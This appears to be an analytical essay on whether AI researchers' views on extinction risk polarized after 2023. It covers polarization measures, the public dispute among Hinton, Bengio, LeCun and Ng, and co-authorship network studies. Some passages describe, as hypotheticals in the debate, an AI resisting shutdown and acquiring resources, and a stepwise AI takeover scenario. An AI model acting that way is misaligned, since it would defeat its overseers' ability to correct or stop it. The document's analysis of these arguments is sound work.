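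Bounded confidence and group polarization can both produce two camps, but the camps should end up in different places. Under bounded confidence, people average the opinions close to their own. They never move beyond the most extreme opinion they take into account, so the outermost people move inwards. In the five-person example, the low camp settles at 10%, the average of its members' starting estimates, whereas group polarization would have pushed it lower. The standard deviation of all five estimates falls slightly, from 27.3 to 26.9 points, even though the group has split into two tight clusters.

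*Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022), another review, lists bounded confidence as one of the few mechanisms of this kind with some experimental support. But the basic models leave out evidence, such as papers and tests of AI systems, so a camp that has stopped listening to the other side can never learn that it was wrong. Real researchers do get news from outside their camp, so the models probably go too far in predicting a permanent split.

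### Measuring a split

In a June 1995 poll, 86% of Americans agreed that people in their country once had more in common and shared more values. That summer Warren Rudman, a retired senator, said the growing partisanship in Congress reflected polarization in the country. In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) tested whether the public had polarized, using two national surveys that had repeated the same questions for about 20 years. They found little polarization except in attitudes to abortion and in the gap between people who identified as Republicans and as Democrats.

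DiMaggio and colleagues distinguish polarization as a state (how opposed opinions are at a given time) from polarization as a process (an increase in that opposition). A single survey of AI researchers can show only the state. To find out what the surge of 2023 changed, we need answers to the same question from comparable people before and after it.

They also separate several properties that people tend to lump together. They measure dispersion, or spread, with the variance, the square of the standard deviation. They measure bimodality, the clustering of opinions around two peaks, with kurtosis, which divides the average fourth power of people's distances from the mean by the square of the variance. They subtract 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. A flatter distribution scores below zero, and two equal peaks with nobody between them score −2.

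A group's answers can have two distinct peaks but little spread, or the reverse. If half the researchers in a field say 8% and half say 12%, kurtosis is −2 but the standard deviation is only 2 points. The answers have two peaks, but hardly anyone would call the field divided. If answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the standard deviation is about 29 points, but there are no camps.

Dispersion and bimodality describe answers to one question. Measuring sorting, the alignment of opinions with other opinions or with group membership, takes more data. To explain why sorting matters, DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a country where everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks which extreme by flipping a coin. Each issue alone looks as polarized as possible, but people who agree on one issue are as likely as not to disagree on the next, so nobody can form a lasting camp. The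 researchers expect such a country to suffer "gridlock, not civil strife".

One form of sorting, called constraint, is the tendency of opinions on different questions to go together. In AI, this would mean that someone's estimate of extinction risk predicted their views on pausing development, on releasing models openly and on whether present harms deserve more attention. Cronbach's alpha measures constraint on a scale that normally runs from 0, when answers are unrelated, to 1, when they vary together exactly. For two questions with equally spread answers and a correlation of 0.5, alpha is 0.67.

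The other form, consolidation, is the alignment of opinions with social groups, such as parties, employers or research fields. A difference in averages isn't enough to show it. For example, AI safety researchers might average 40% and other AI researchers 10%. If nearly all the safety researchers say between 35% and 45%, the two groups are far apart. If half of them say 5% and half say 75%, the average is still 40%, but half the safety researchers are close to the other AI researchers. DiMaggio and colleagues count two groups as polarized only if they are far apart and the members of each largely agree.

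Sorting can increase while the spread of opinion stays the same. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, added newer survey data and still found little general polarization. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) point out in *Partisans without constraint* that Americans' attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, even though voters had become more partisan. Baldassarri and Bearman (2007) suggest that many observers saw a country splitting apart partly because they were watching political elites. Someone watching Hinton and LeCun's quarrel could just as easily conclude that wider opinion on AI risk had split.

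Surveys can also mislead. DiMaggio and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know", and acknowledged that if moderates increasingly chose that answer, opinion would look more polarized than it was. This could matter even more for extinction risk, where a thoughtful person might well decline to give a number. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In 1980, one of the national surveys included both the old and revised versions of its abortion question, and the revised version produced slightly more polarized answers.

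### Why lopsided answers can look like two camps

Estimates of extinction risk can't go below zero, so if most people give low numbers and a few give very high ones, the distribution has a long tail on one side. This causes trouble for a popular shortcut, the bimodality coefficient:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

The bimodality coefficient is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis is calculated without subtracting 3. A bell curve scores 1/3, and a distribution with all its values at two points scores 1. Analysts usually take a score above 5/9 (about 0.556) as a sign of two peaks, because an evenly spread distribution scores 5/9.

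The exponential distribution also falls exactly on the borderline, even though it has a single peak at zero and declines steadily from there. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9, so its bimodality coefficient is (2² + 1)/9 = 5/9.

Lopsided survey answers can score much higher than that. If 60 out of 100 researchers say 0%, 20 say 10%, 10 say 20%, five say 30%, three say 40% and two say 50%, the coefficient is about 0.7, even though each higher answer is less common than the one before and there is no second peak. The coefficient also reaches 1 whenever everyone picks one of just two answers, so a near-consensus in which 97 people pick one answer and three pick the other would score as a perfect split.

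In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) constructed a lopsided sample with one peak that scored higher on the bimodality coefficient, a measure used to detect two peaks, than a sample with two clear peaks. They recommend also using the dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having one peak, and looking at a graph of the answers when the two methods disagree. The graph needs careful reading too, because people like round numbers and a bump at 50% may include many people who mean "I have no idea".

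The choice of scale also affects what counts as a split. In percentage points, Ng's one in 10 million and a colleague's 1% are nearly the same. In odds, they differ by a factor of about 100,000, while 1% and 99% differ by a factor of only about 10,000. Percentage points suit someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, but they can hide a real disagreement among skeptics. They would also hide group polarization in a skeptical camp, since someone who starts at 1% can move down by at most one point.

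### What each hypothesis predicts

A shrinking spread of opinion is the clearest sign against a split, but it doesn't prove that people copied one another, since researchers who learn from the same evidence also converge. Opinions can scatter without clustering, so a growing spread doesn't prove there are two camps.

In the table, "centre" means the typical opinion, such as the median estimate, and "dissent" means how often people openly disagree with those around them. If a hypothesis involves camps, the spread within each camp and the spread of the whole population can move in opposite directions, as they did in Colorado.

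| Hypothesis | Centre | Spread | Peaks | Dissent | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Stays where it was | Stays the same | Same as before | As common as before | Stays the same |
| Informational cascade across the field | Moves towards the view of those who spoke first | Shrinks sharply in yes-or-no choices, only slightly in private estimates | One | Rare until new evidence ends the cascade | Stays weak |
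| Reputational cascade across the field | Moves in public, much less in anonymous answers | Shrinks in public, much less in anonymous answers | One in public | Rare in public, common in anonymous answers | Weak in public |
| Learning from shared evidence | Moves with the evidence | Shrinks in public and in private | One | Fades as doubters change their minds | Weakens |
| Group polarization in one like-minded field | Moves further in the direction it already leaned | Shrinks | One | Becomes rarer | Stays weak |
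| Group polarization in opposed camps | Each camp's centre moves outwards; the overall centre may not move | Grows overall, shrinks within each camp | Two, moving apart | Rare within camps, common between them | Strengthens |
| Agreement within camps and distance between them, from bounded confidence or local cascades | Under bounded confidence, each camp settles inside its starting range; under local cascades, it follows its first speakers | May barely change overall, shrinks within each camp | Two, becoming narrower | Rare within camps, common between them | Strengthens |

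## What prominent researchers and commentators said in public

Prominent figures left the most detailed record of the 2023 dispute, in letters, interviews, essays and social media posts. The dates of these statements help test for a cascade, since people can only copy those who spoke before them. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried in 2023, while LeCun and Ng repeated views they had held for years, often in stronger language.

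### March and April: the pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, gives 22 March as the publication date of its pause letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, date its release to Tuesday 28 March, which fits better with Bengio signing on the 29th. The letter included questions about propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs, as well as whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the proposal didn't cover all AI research or products already on the market, and warned that its explanations didn't necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

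Some of the early signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and Chinese President Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying new names.

Some of the first detailed criticism of the pause letter came from researchers who worried about AI for different reasons. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which described harms from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. On 31 March the paper's four listed authors objected to the use of their work. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted attention on exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they wanted the law to hold companies responsible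 for what their systems produce. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

On 7 April LeCun and Ng held a live online discussion, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and said governments should regulate products but not research. Ng thought a six-month delay would achieve little when human-level AI might take perhaps 50 years to reach. He also thought that only governments could enforce a pause, and that government enforcement would be worse. Asked why Bengio had signed, LeCun said he had slightly different politics and was more suspicious of companies that control a technology for profit. Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause, according to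 ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

The following week Ng (2023), in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, complained that doomsayers had done a much better job than optimists of framing the public story. He also thanked Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", for her line-by-line critique of the letter. Ng thought AI was already improving millions of lives, while Bender thought companies were exaggerating its abilities and hurting people with it. But both rejected the warnings about runaway AI, so a scale that runs only from "worried about extinction" to "not worried" would put them side by side. The public argument already had at least three sides by mid-April.

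### May: Hinton leaves Google, and the extinction statement

Hinton's interview with the New York Times appeared on Monday 1 May. He said that part of him regretted his life's work and that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things" (Fortune, 2023). He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He said he had not signed the pause letter because he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he quit.

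Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, dates Hinton's resignation to 31 March, though other reports put it in April. Either way, Hinton had made up his mind some time before the public heard about it, so the order in which people announced their concern is only a rough guide to the order in which they became concerned. Hinton later told an audience in Cambridge that he had decided to "shout fire" without knowing "which way to run".

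The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May with more than 350 signatures, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and a third Turing Award winner, the cryptographer Martin Hellman. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which listed these names, staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and no leaders from Meta signed. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

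Gates, who had opposed the pause in April, signed the extinction statement. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think a danger deserves more attention and still think a six-month pause is a poor response to it.

### June: an attempt at consensus

Ng responded to the extinction statement within about a week. In *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*, an issue of his newsletter The Batch, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose a meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected some of the signatories so highly that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind. He promised to talk to people who believed in the risk and report back.

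On 11 June, Ng posted a conversation with Hinton in which both argued that AI researchers should work towards a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had on global warming. Hinton's reason, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, was that when researchers disagree, others can "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". They also discussed whether chatbots understand what they are saying. Hinton thought they do, and that settling this question would bring researchers closer to agreement on the risks.

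LeCun made his "preposterously ridiculous" remark two days later, at a press event in Paris. He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people but, as Taylor reported, called the fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

Business leaders were divided too. At a Yale summit that same week, 119 chief executives answered a survey about whether AI could destroy humanity. Taylor reported that 8% thought it had the potential to do so within five years and another 34% within ten, while 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The attendees were invited, so they may not represent chief executives in general. None of the reported answers fits someone who thought a catastrophe was possible but very unlikely, or possible in 30 years. The survey shows that leaders of large companies still disagreed in June, but opinions spread evenly across a range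 could have produced the same 42–58 split as two hostile camps.

### October to December: accusations

In late October Bengio, Hinton and 22 other academics and experts published a paper on managing AI risks. They proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to VentureBeat. A few days later Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source software. He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

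Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and called this "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. On 29 October Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms", in a post reproduced by DailyAI. In his reply, quoted by Futurism, LeCun named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the people "doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment".

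On 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit began, the nonprofit Mozilla published a joint statement arguing that openness and broad access make AI safer. LeCun and Ng both signed it, giving skeptics of the extinction warnings an open letter of their own.

On 6 December Ng and Bengio submitted written statements to the same US Senate forum. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) begins with the speed of progress since 2019, when the most advanced model couldn't reliably count to ten. Ng reported in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk and still didn't see a plausible path to extinction.

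### LeCun's arguments

LeCun's main argument is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. He thinks humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, and that species without that history have no such drive. He concludes that engineers can build machines that are both highly intelligent and submissive. He had published this argument in *Scientific American* in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. In April 2023 he added that it would be strange if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but not to give them good objectives.

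The best reply is that a machine doesn't need a drive to dominate to seek power. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually achieve more of it with extra money and computers, and none of it if someone switches the system off. A system told to reduce pollution might resist being shut down for the same reason that a chess program protects its queen. Joe Carlsmith developed this argument at length in a 2022 report, which the pause letter cited. This problem is serious for systems like ChatGPT because engineers train them on examples and feedback, and can't simply write in an objective and check that the system has adopted it.

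LeCun answers that dangerous systems won't resemble ChatGPT, and that new designs will be much more controllable. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which kind of system reaches superhuman ability first. If companies build superhuman AI with today's training methods, his reassurance about good design won't apply.

He also argues that it is too early to worry. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he says, because nobody had built one, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He said human-level AI was still distant, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a language model needs roughly a trillion words of text, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. Language models have since become much better at planning and long tasks, so evidence from 2023 systems now supports his case much less. The turbojet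 comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from failures, which they could not do if the first one killed everyone.

LeCun is confident that people would stop in time. In Paris he said that if a system turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". Six months after the pause letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This is a reason to doubt LeCun's view, because a company that recognised a danger might still build the system for fear that a rival would.

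LeCun thinks the greater danger is that a few companies will control AI, so he wants openly available models. Critics reply that open models also help people who want to commit cyberattacks or make biological weapons, a worry The Decoder describes in its report on his interview with the *Financial Times*. Openness is also in some tension with two reassurances from his own side. LeCun told his Paris audience that AI will run in a data center with an off switch, and Ng pointed out in April that governments can order companies to shut down their servers, but neither safeguard works well once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

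### Ng's arguments

Ng puts less weight on what machines want and more on how many things would have to go wrong. In his Senate statement he broke an AI takeover over the next 100 years into three steps. First, one of the world's leading systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 0.1%). Second, other leading systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1%). Third, it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). Multiplied together, these give

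0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

The figure people usually quote as Andrew Ng's estimate of extinction risk comes from a calculation he called hypothetical, with debatable assumptions. It covers only an AI takeover, though he did believe the risk of that was vanishingly small. He discussed AI-assisted biological weapons separately and gave no number for them.

The obvious weakness is in the second step. Multiplying the numbers is valid only if each is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If a leading system has gone wrong because of a flaw in how companies train AI, the systems supposed to catch it may have the same flaw. Suppose the chance that they fail is then 50%, and the chance of the third step is 10% because a rogue system with no effective opponents has more time to find a way. The result is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 20,000.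 If the first step has a 10% chance instead of 0.1%, the result rises to one in 200. The calculation helps locate the disagreement, but the result depends almost entirely on the probabilities people choose.

Ng also argued that people overestimate rare disasters. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that people asked about a tsunami picture one, which makes it seem more likely. But for the same reason, researchers who had never clearly pictured an AI takeover might underestimate its likelihood. Ng argued more convincingly in the same statement that regulators shouldn't settle the question by "simply appealing to authority and taking the average of people's opinions".

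He also argued that the warnings themselves do harm. He told senators that some students were avoiding AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction, and that lawmakers with little time might neglect real harms. He compared regulating large models to regulating powerful electric motors, since either can go into a medical device or a weapon and the use is what matters. The comparison works well for AI as a tool, but less well for the risk Hinton and Bengio describe, in which the system itself chooses a harmful course of action, because a motor can't make choices.

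LeCun and Ng agreed more on policy than on the reasons for it. In April LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, whereas Ng thought there might be some sort of human-level AI in 30 or 50 years. LeCun's optimism therefore depended more on good design, while Ng's depended more on human-level AI being far off and on the low odds of each step.

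Ng and LeCun also judged their opponents differently. The *Australian Financial Review* reported that Ng accused large companies of "lying". LeCun said he hadn't used that word and believed some of the companies' leaders were genuinely worried, though arrogant and wrong. Ng was more willing than LeCun to be persuaded, at least in June.

### Why a list of signatures can't show convergence

Both sides claimed wide support. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Ng relayed the view of Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community didn't share the concerns about existential risk. According to another report in The Decoder, LeCun claimed that most academics supported open research, with Hinton, Bengio and Russell as notable exceptions. None of this shows how opinion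 among researchers was changing.

The pause letter had more than 2,000 signatures on 31 March, more than 27,000 when MIT Sloan reported on a talk by Hinton that spring, and more than 30,000 by September. It now has 31,810. The total rises regardless of how opinion changes, because signatories rarely withdraw and opponents have nowhere to sign.

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 4,000 agree with a letter and 1,000 have heard about it and signed. A year later only 3,000 agree, but half of them have signed. The list has grown from 1,000 names to at least 1,500, while support has fallen from 40% to 30%.

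Signatures also show very little about how strongly people believe something. A researcher who puts extinction risk at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both sincerely sign the extinction statement, since even a 1% risk might well deserve to be a global priority. If the first later lowers their estimate to 0.5% and the second raises theirs to 70%, both names stay on the list even though the two researchers now disagree more.

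Missing names are just as hard to interpret. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter because he still worked at Google. LeCun didn't sign because he thought it was a terrible idea, though his name appeared on the letter until the institute removed the fake signature. Hinton had probably made up his mind by March, but a later reader comparing the two lists might conclude that he was won over between March and May.

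### Who stood to gain

If Ng's and LeCun's accusations were right, companies selling access to closed models would support the extinction warnings and companies giving models away would not. The signatures fit this pattern fairly well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, while Meta, which had released its Llama models openly, did not take part. Licences or heavy reporting rules would probably hurt a startup building on a free model more than an established laboratory with a legal department.

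The same pattern could arise even if nobody was being cynical. People who worry about AI may prefer to work at a company that keeps its models under control, and people who value openness may prefer Meta. LeCun's 2019 article shows that he held his views before Llama existed, but he had already worked at Facebook for about six years, so we can't use the article to separate his convictions from his employer's interests either.

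The skeptics also had business interests in AI. Ng runs businesses that teach, build and invest in AI, and Marc Andreessen, another prominent critic of the warnings, co-founded a venture capital firm that backs AI startups. *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed*, published by The Star in December 2023, reported that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules in their own favour, and that different companies wanted different rules. On the other side, Elon Musk signed the letter asking for a pause and launched a rival to OpenAI in the same year. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

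Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are the hardest to explain by financial interest. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio was the only one of the three laureates who had never taken a job with a technology giant, according to IBJ's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. Ng suggested that people who warn about AI gain attention from it. Hinton and Bengio may have, but both were already among the most cited computer scientists in the world. Still, Hinton's reply to Ng doesn't rule out that companies were exploiting the fear, because a company can profit from a warning that is sincere and correct.

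By 2024 Ng had become more careful with arguments about people's motives. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he listed several incentives for spreading fear, but added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that a policy's merits should carry the most weight.

### Cascade theory as a weapon

Andreessen argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that fear of AI was the latest in a series of moral panics about new technologies. Ng recommended the argument in The Batch, along with a website of past panics, such as the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. In October Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* went further and claimed that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

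In *Availability Cascades*, an undated essay that never mentions AI, Andreessen also calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He argues that the purpose of journalists, politicians, activists and experts is to start such cascades, and describes the essay as an attempt to start one about availability cascades.

On this theory, Hinton and Bengio supplied a frightening image in the spring of 2023, newspapers repeated it, and everyone else joined in to avoid being left out. But the theory doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. Andreessen himself concedes that the presence or size of a cascade doesn't indicate whether its subject is important. The theory also applies to his own side. Someone who has just read about elevators and brain fever will more easily think of false alarms than of warnings that turned out to be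 right, such as those about asbestos or leaded petrol. If investors and executives keep repeating stories of false alarms, they can spread complacency in the same way that activists can spread fear.

### Did people follow one another?

The most famous researchers show little sign of having copied each other's views. Bengio had spoken for years about nearer-term problems, such as automated weapons and biased data, and wrote in October 2023 that his apprehension had grown steadily as language models improved over the previous year. Hinton also pointed to the technology, arguing for example that digital minds are in a sense immortal because the same system can run on new hardware when the old hardware fails. Some mutual influence is likely, since the two had been close colleagues for decades and people don't always know what has influenced them. But the reasons they gave suggest that shared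 evidence influenced them more than deference did.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had been one of deep learning's most persistent critics, and as late as 2022 Hinton and LeCun were both publicly disputing his view that the method had "hit a wall". After Hinton's interview, however, Marcus wrote that Hinton had "converged on his own" to a very similar position on AI risk, and added in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on technical details. Neither had much reason to defer to the other, so their agreement is better evidence than two signatures from close collaborators would be. It isn't fully independent, since both were reacting to the same chatbots.

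Because of who had signed the extinction statement, Ng spent time on the question, talked to people he respected and listened to their reasons. By December his opinion was much the same. In an informational cascade, he would have given more weight to his colleagues' beliefs and less to his own failure to find a plausible path to extinction. His conversation with Hinton also fits poorly with a bounded-confidence model, in which people so far apart ignore each other, because the two listened carefully even though neither changed his view much.

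Some less prominent signatories may still have copied the better-known ones. Most of the 350 initial signatories never explained in public why they signed, and some surely gave weight to Hinton's name. The Center for AI Safety wanted the statement to create "common knowledge," which would have made copying easier.

### Did dissent carry a cost?

A reputational cascade requires that dissenters lose standing, but LeCun and Ng dissented publicly within two weeks of the pause letter and continued to do so. Journalists sought them out, and Ng was invited to the same Senate forum as Bengio. Their friendships survived as well. During the October quarrel, Ng posted a photo of himself at Hinton's Google retirement party, and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about disagreeing on important things and remaining good friends.

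There is better evidence of pressure on people who criticised the companies building AI. Hinton kept his concerns largely to himself until he left Google. Timnit Gebru and Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", lost their jobs at Google in 2020 and 2021 after conflicts that began over that paper. This pressure came from an employer, and it discouraged warnings about AI rather than doubts about those warnings.

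Famous people, however, are the least likely to suffer for an unpopular opinion. A junior researcher might have been more careful about calling the extinction statement ridiculous at a laboratory whose chief executive had signed it, or about endorsing it at Meta. Manning's quiet majority may have kept quiet for reasons like these, or because they were busy with other work and nobody had asked them. Public statements don't show which explanation is right.

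### The same people in late 2026

The four best-known figures are still on the sides they took in 2023.

| Person | Before 2023 | During 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Thought machines smarter than people were decades away | Left Google and warned of extinction | Still very worried, with an idea for prevention |
| Bengio | Concerned mostly about nearer-term harms | Signed both letters and warned of rogue AI | Urges safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies |
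| LeCun | Argued in 2019 that machines wouldn't want power | Called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" | Has "zero concerns" about human extinction |
| Ng | Compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars | Put the odds of a takeover that kills everyone at one in 10 million | Still calls the warnings science fiction |

The skeptics' language has become blunter. In 2024 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "complete B.S.", according to TechSpot. That October, Ng wrote in The Batch that he had seen people make mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise, become more alarmist, and then continue because they wanted to stay consistent. This explanation is plausible and close to the social comparison that drives group polarization, but it could also describe a skeptic who is praised for mocking the warnings. However, LeCun and Ng were already so unworried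 that stronger language may be the only change an outsider could see.

The worried side has changed more, mainly in what its members want done. In 2023 Hinton said he wished he had a simple solution to push but didn't. By 2025, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he was arguing that developers should try to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. He had expressed regret on leaving Google, but he now said he didn't feel very guilty because AI might have arrived "a week or two" later without him.

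In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. More than 134,000 people have signed, including Hinton and Bengio. The demand is much stronger than a six-month pause, and the prohibition would stay in place for as long as scientists remained divided over safety.

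The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not sign this one. In October 2026 Bengio went further and published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He was addressing people who already agreed with him that AI could be extremely dangerous. Some had joined those companies because of that danger, believing that careful people should build the technology.

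## Collaboration networks, social media and recorded debates

A letter shows who was willing to sign it, but not whom the signatories work with, argue with or listen to, and theories of polarization depend heavily on those contacts. If the worried and the unworried are real groups, each should hear mostly from its own members, whereas if they are only convenient labels, people on supposedly opposite sides should often work together and many should fit on neither side.

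### Safety and ethics

A popular account divides researchers into an "AI safety" camp, which worries about future systems that escape human control, and an "AI ethics" camp, which worries about harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), an essay first posted in December 2023, describes how the two came to look like enemies. The tension was several years old, but the dispute over the pause letter made it much more visible. News coverage, more open letters and arguments on social media then kept the contrast visible.

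Ethics researchers said that talk of extinction drew money and regulators' attention away from people AI was already hurting. Safety researchers said that their critics answered with ridicule instead of arguments, and that working only on present harms might be futile if a much larger disaster was coming.

Bristow and colleagues accept that some of the differences are real. The deepest is probably that safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build systems they can't control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two fields also grew out of different disciplines and in many cases have had little contact.

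But the essay's main argument is that the division is overstated. Neither group trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and the two support many of the same policies. Many people also don't fit neatly into either group. Bengio has warned about both biased data and extinction, while LeCun and Ng belong to neither group. Open-source developers, venture capitalists and security specialists have their own concerns. The political left and right are each divided over whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously.

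If this is right, sorting is weak, but the essay doesn't measure it. The essay was written to help prevent polarization, without any known comprehensive map of opinion to draw on. It withholds some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of its evidence. Surveying the same people about both kinds of risk is a better test.

Others also found more than two positions. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that*, counted at least three extreme ones in June 2023. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three debates throughout this material. One is about whether people create AI by designing it from the top down or by letting abilities emerge from huge amounts of computation.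 Another is about whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind. Only the third, about how people should use AI, includes the argument over slowing down or speeding up. The interviews were meant to discover how people think about AI, so they can't measure how many people hold each combination of views.

### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed evidence of a real division comes from research papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 about safety or ethics.

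The researchers scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number of safety and ethics keywords it matched in total. A paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. A paper scoring 1 counted as pure safety, one scoring 0 as pure ethics, and anything between as mixed. Each author was scored the same way, using all of their papers. The researchers then linked every two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

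In this network, 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same field. A high share can arise by chance when one field is much larger than the other. For example, if 90% of authors worked on safety, pairing people at random would put 82% of links within one field. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two kinds of random network, called null models. The first kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors. The second kept each author's number of links but changed whom those links led to. The researchers ran each model 1,000 times and report that the real figure was higher than chance could plausibly explain.

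We can estimate the size of the gap from their other results. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These figures imply that the two fields had fairly similar numbers of links. The separation looks large on this measure, because random pairing would have put only about half of all links within one field.

The measure is partly circular. Authors get their labels from their papers, and coauthors share at least one paper, so their labels will tend to match. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written together, because their joint paper would have to contain only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. Yet about 17% of the links cross between the fields. Roytburg and Miller apparently assign mixed authors to one side or the other, which would make the three percentages fit together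 exactly. They can't be right to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field.

This matters because 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers are mixed, while 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. Shuffling the labels also removes the similarity between co-authors that comes from sharing a paper, so the comparison with chance makes the division look bigger than it is.

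A second network in the same study avoids most of this problem. It links papers that share an author, and each paper gets its label from its own keywords. In this network, 71.2% of links stay within one field, compared with about 52% if links were random. Researchers therefore tend to stick to one field, but more than a quarter of the links connect papers in different fields.

The study's best-known claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but its results rank authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then checked how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors. The top 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the chains. But the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, and 77.0% when the links were rewired. A few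 prolific people hold most research networks together, and the figure here would be nearly as high if the labels were random.

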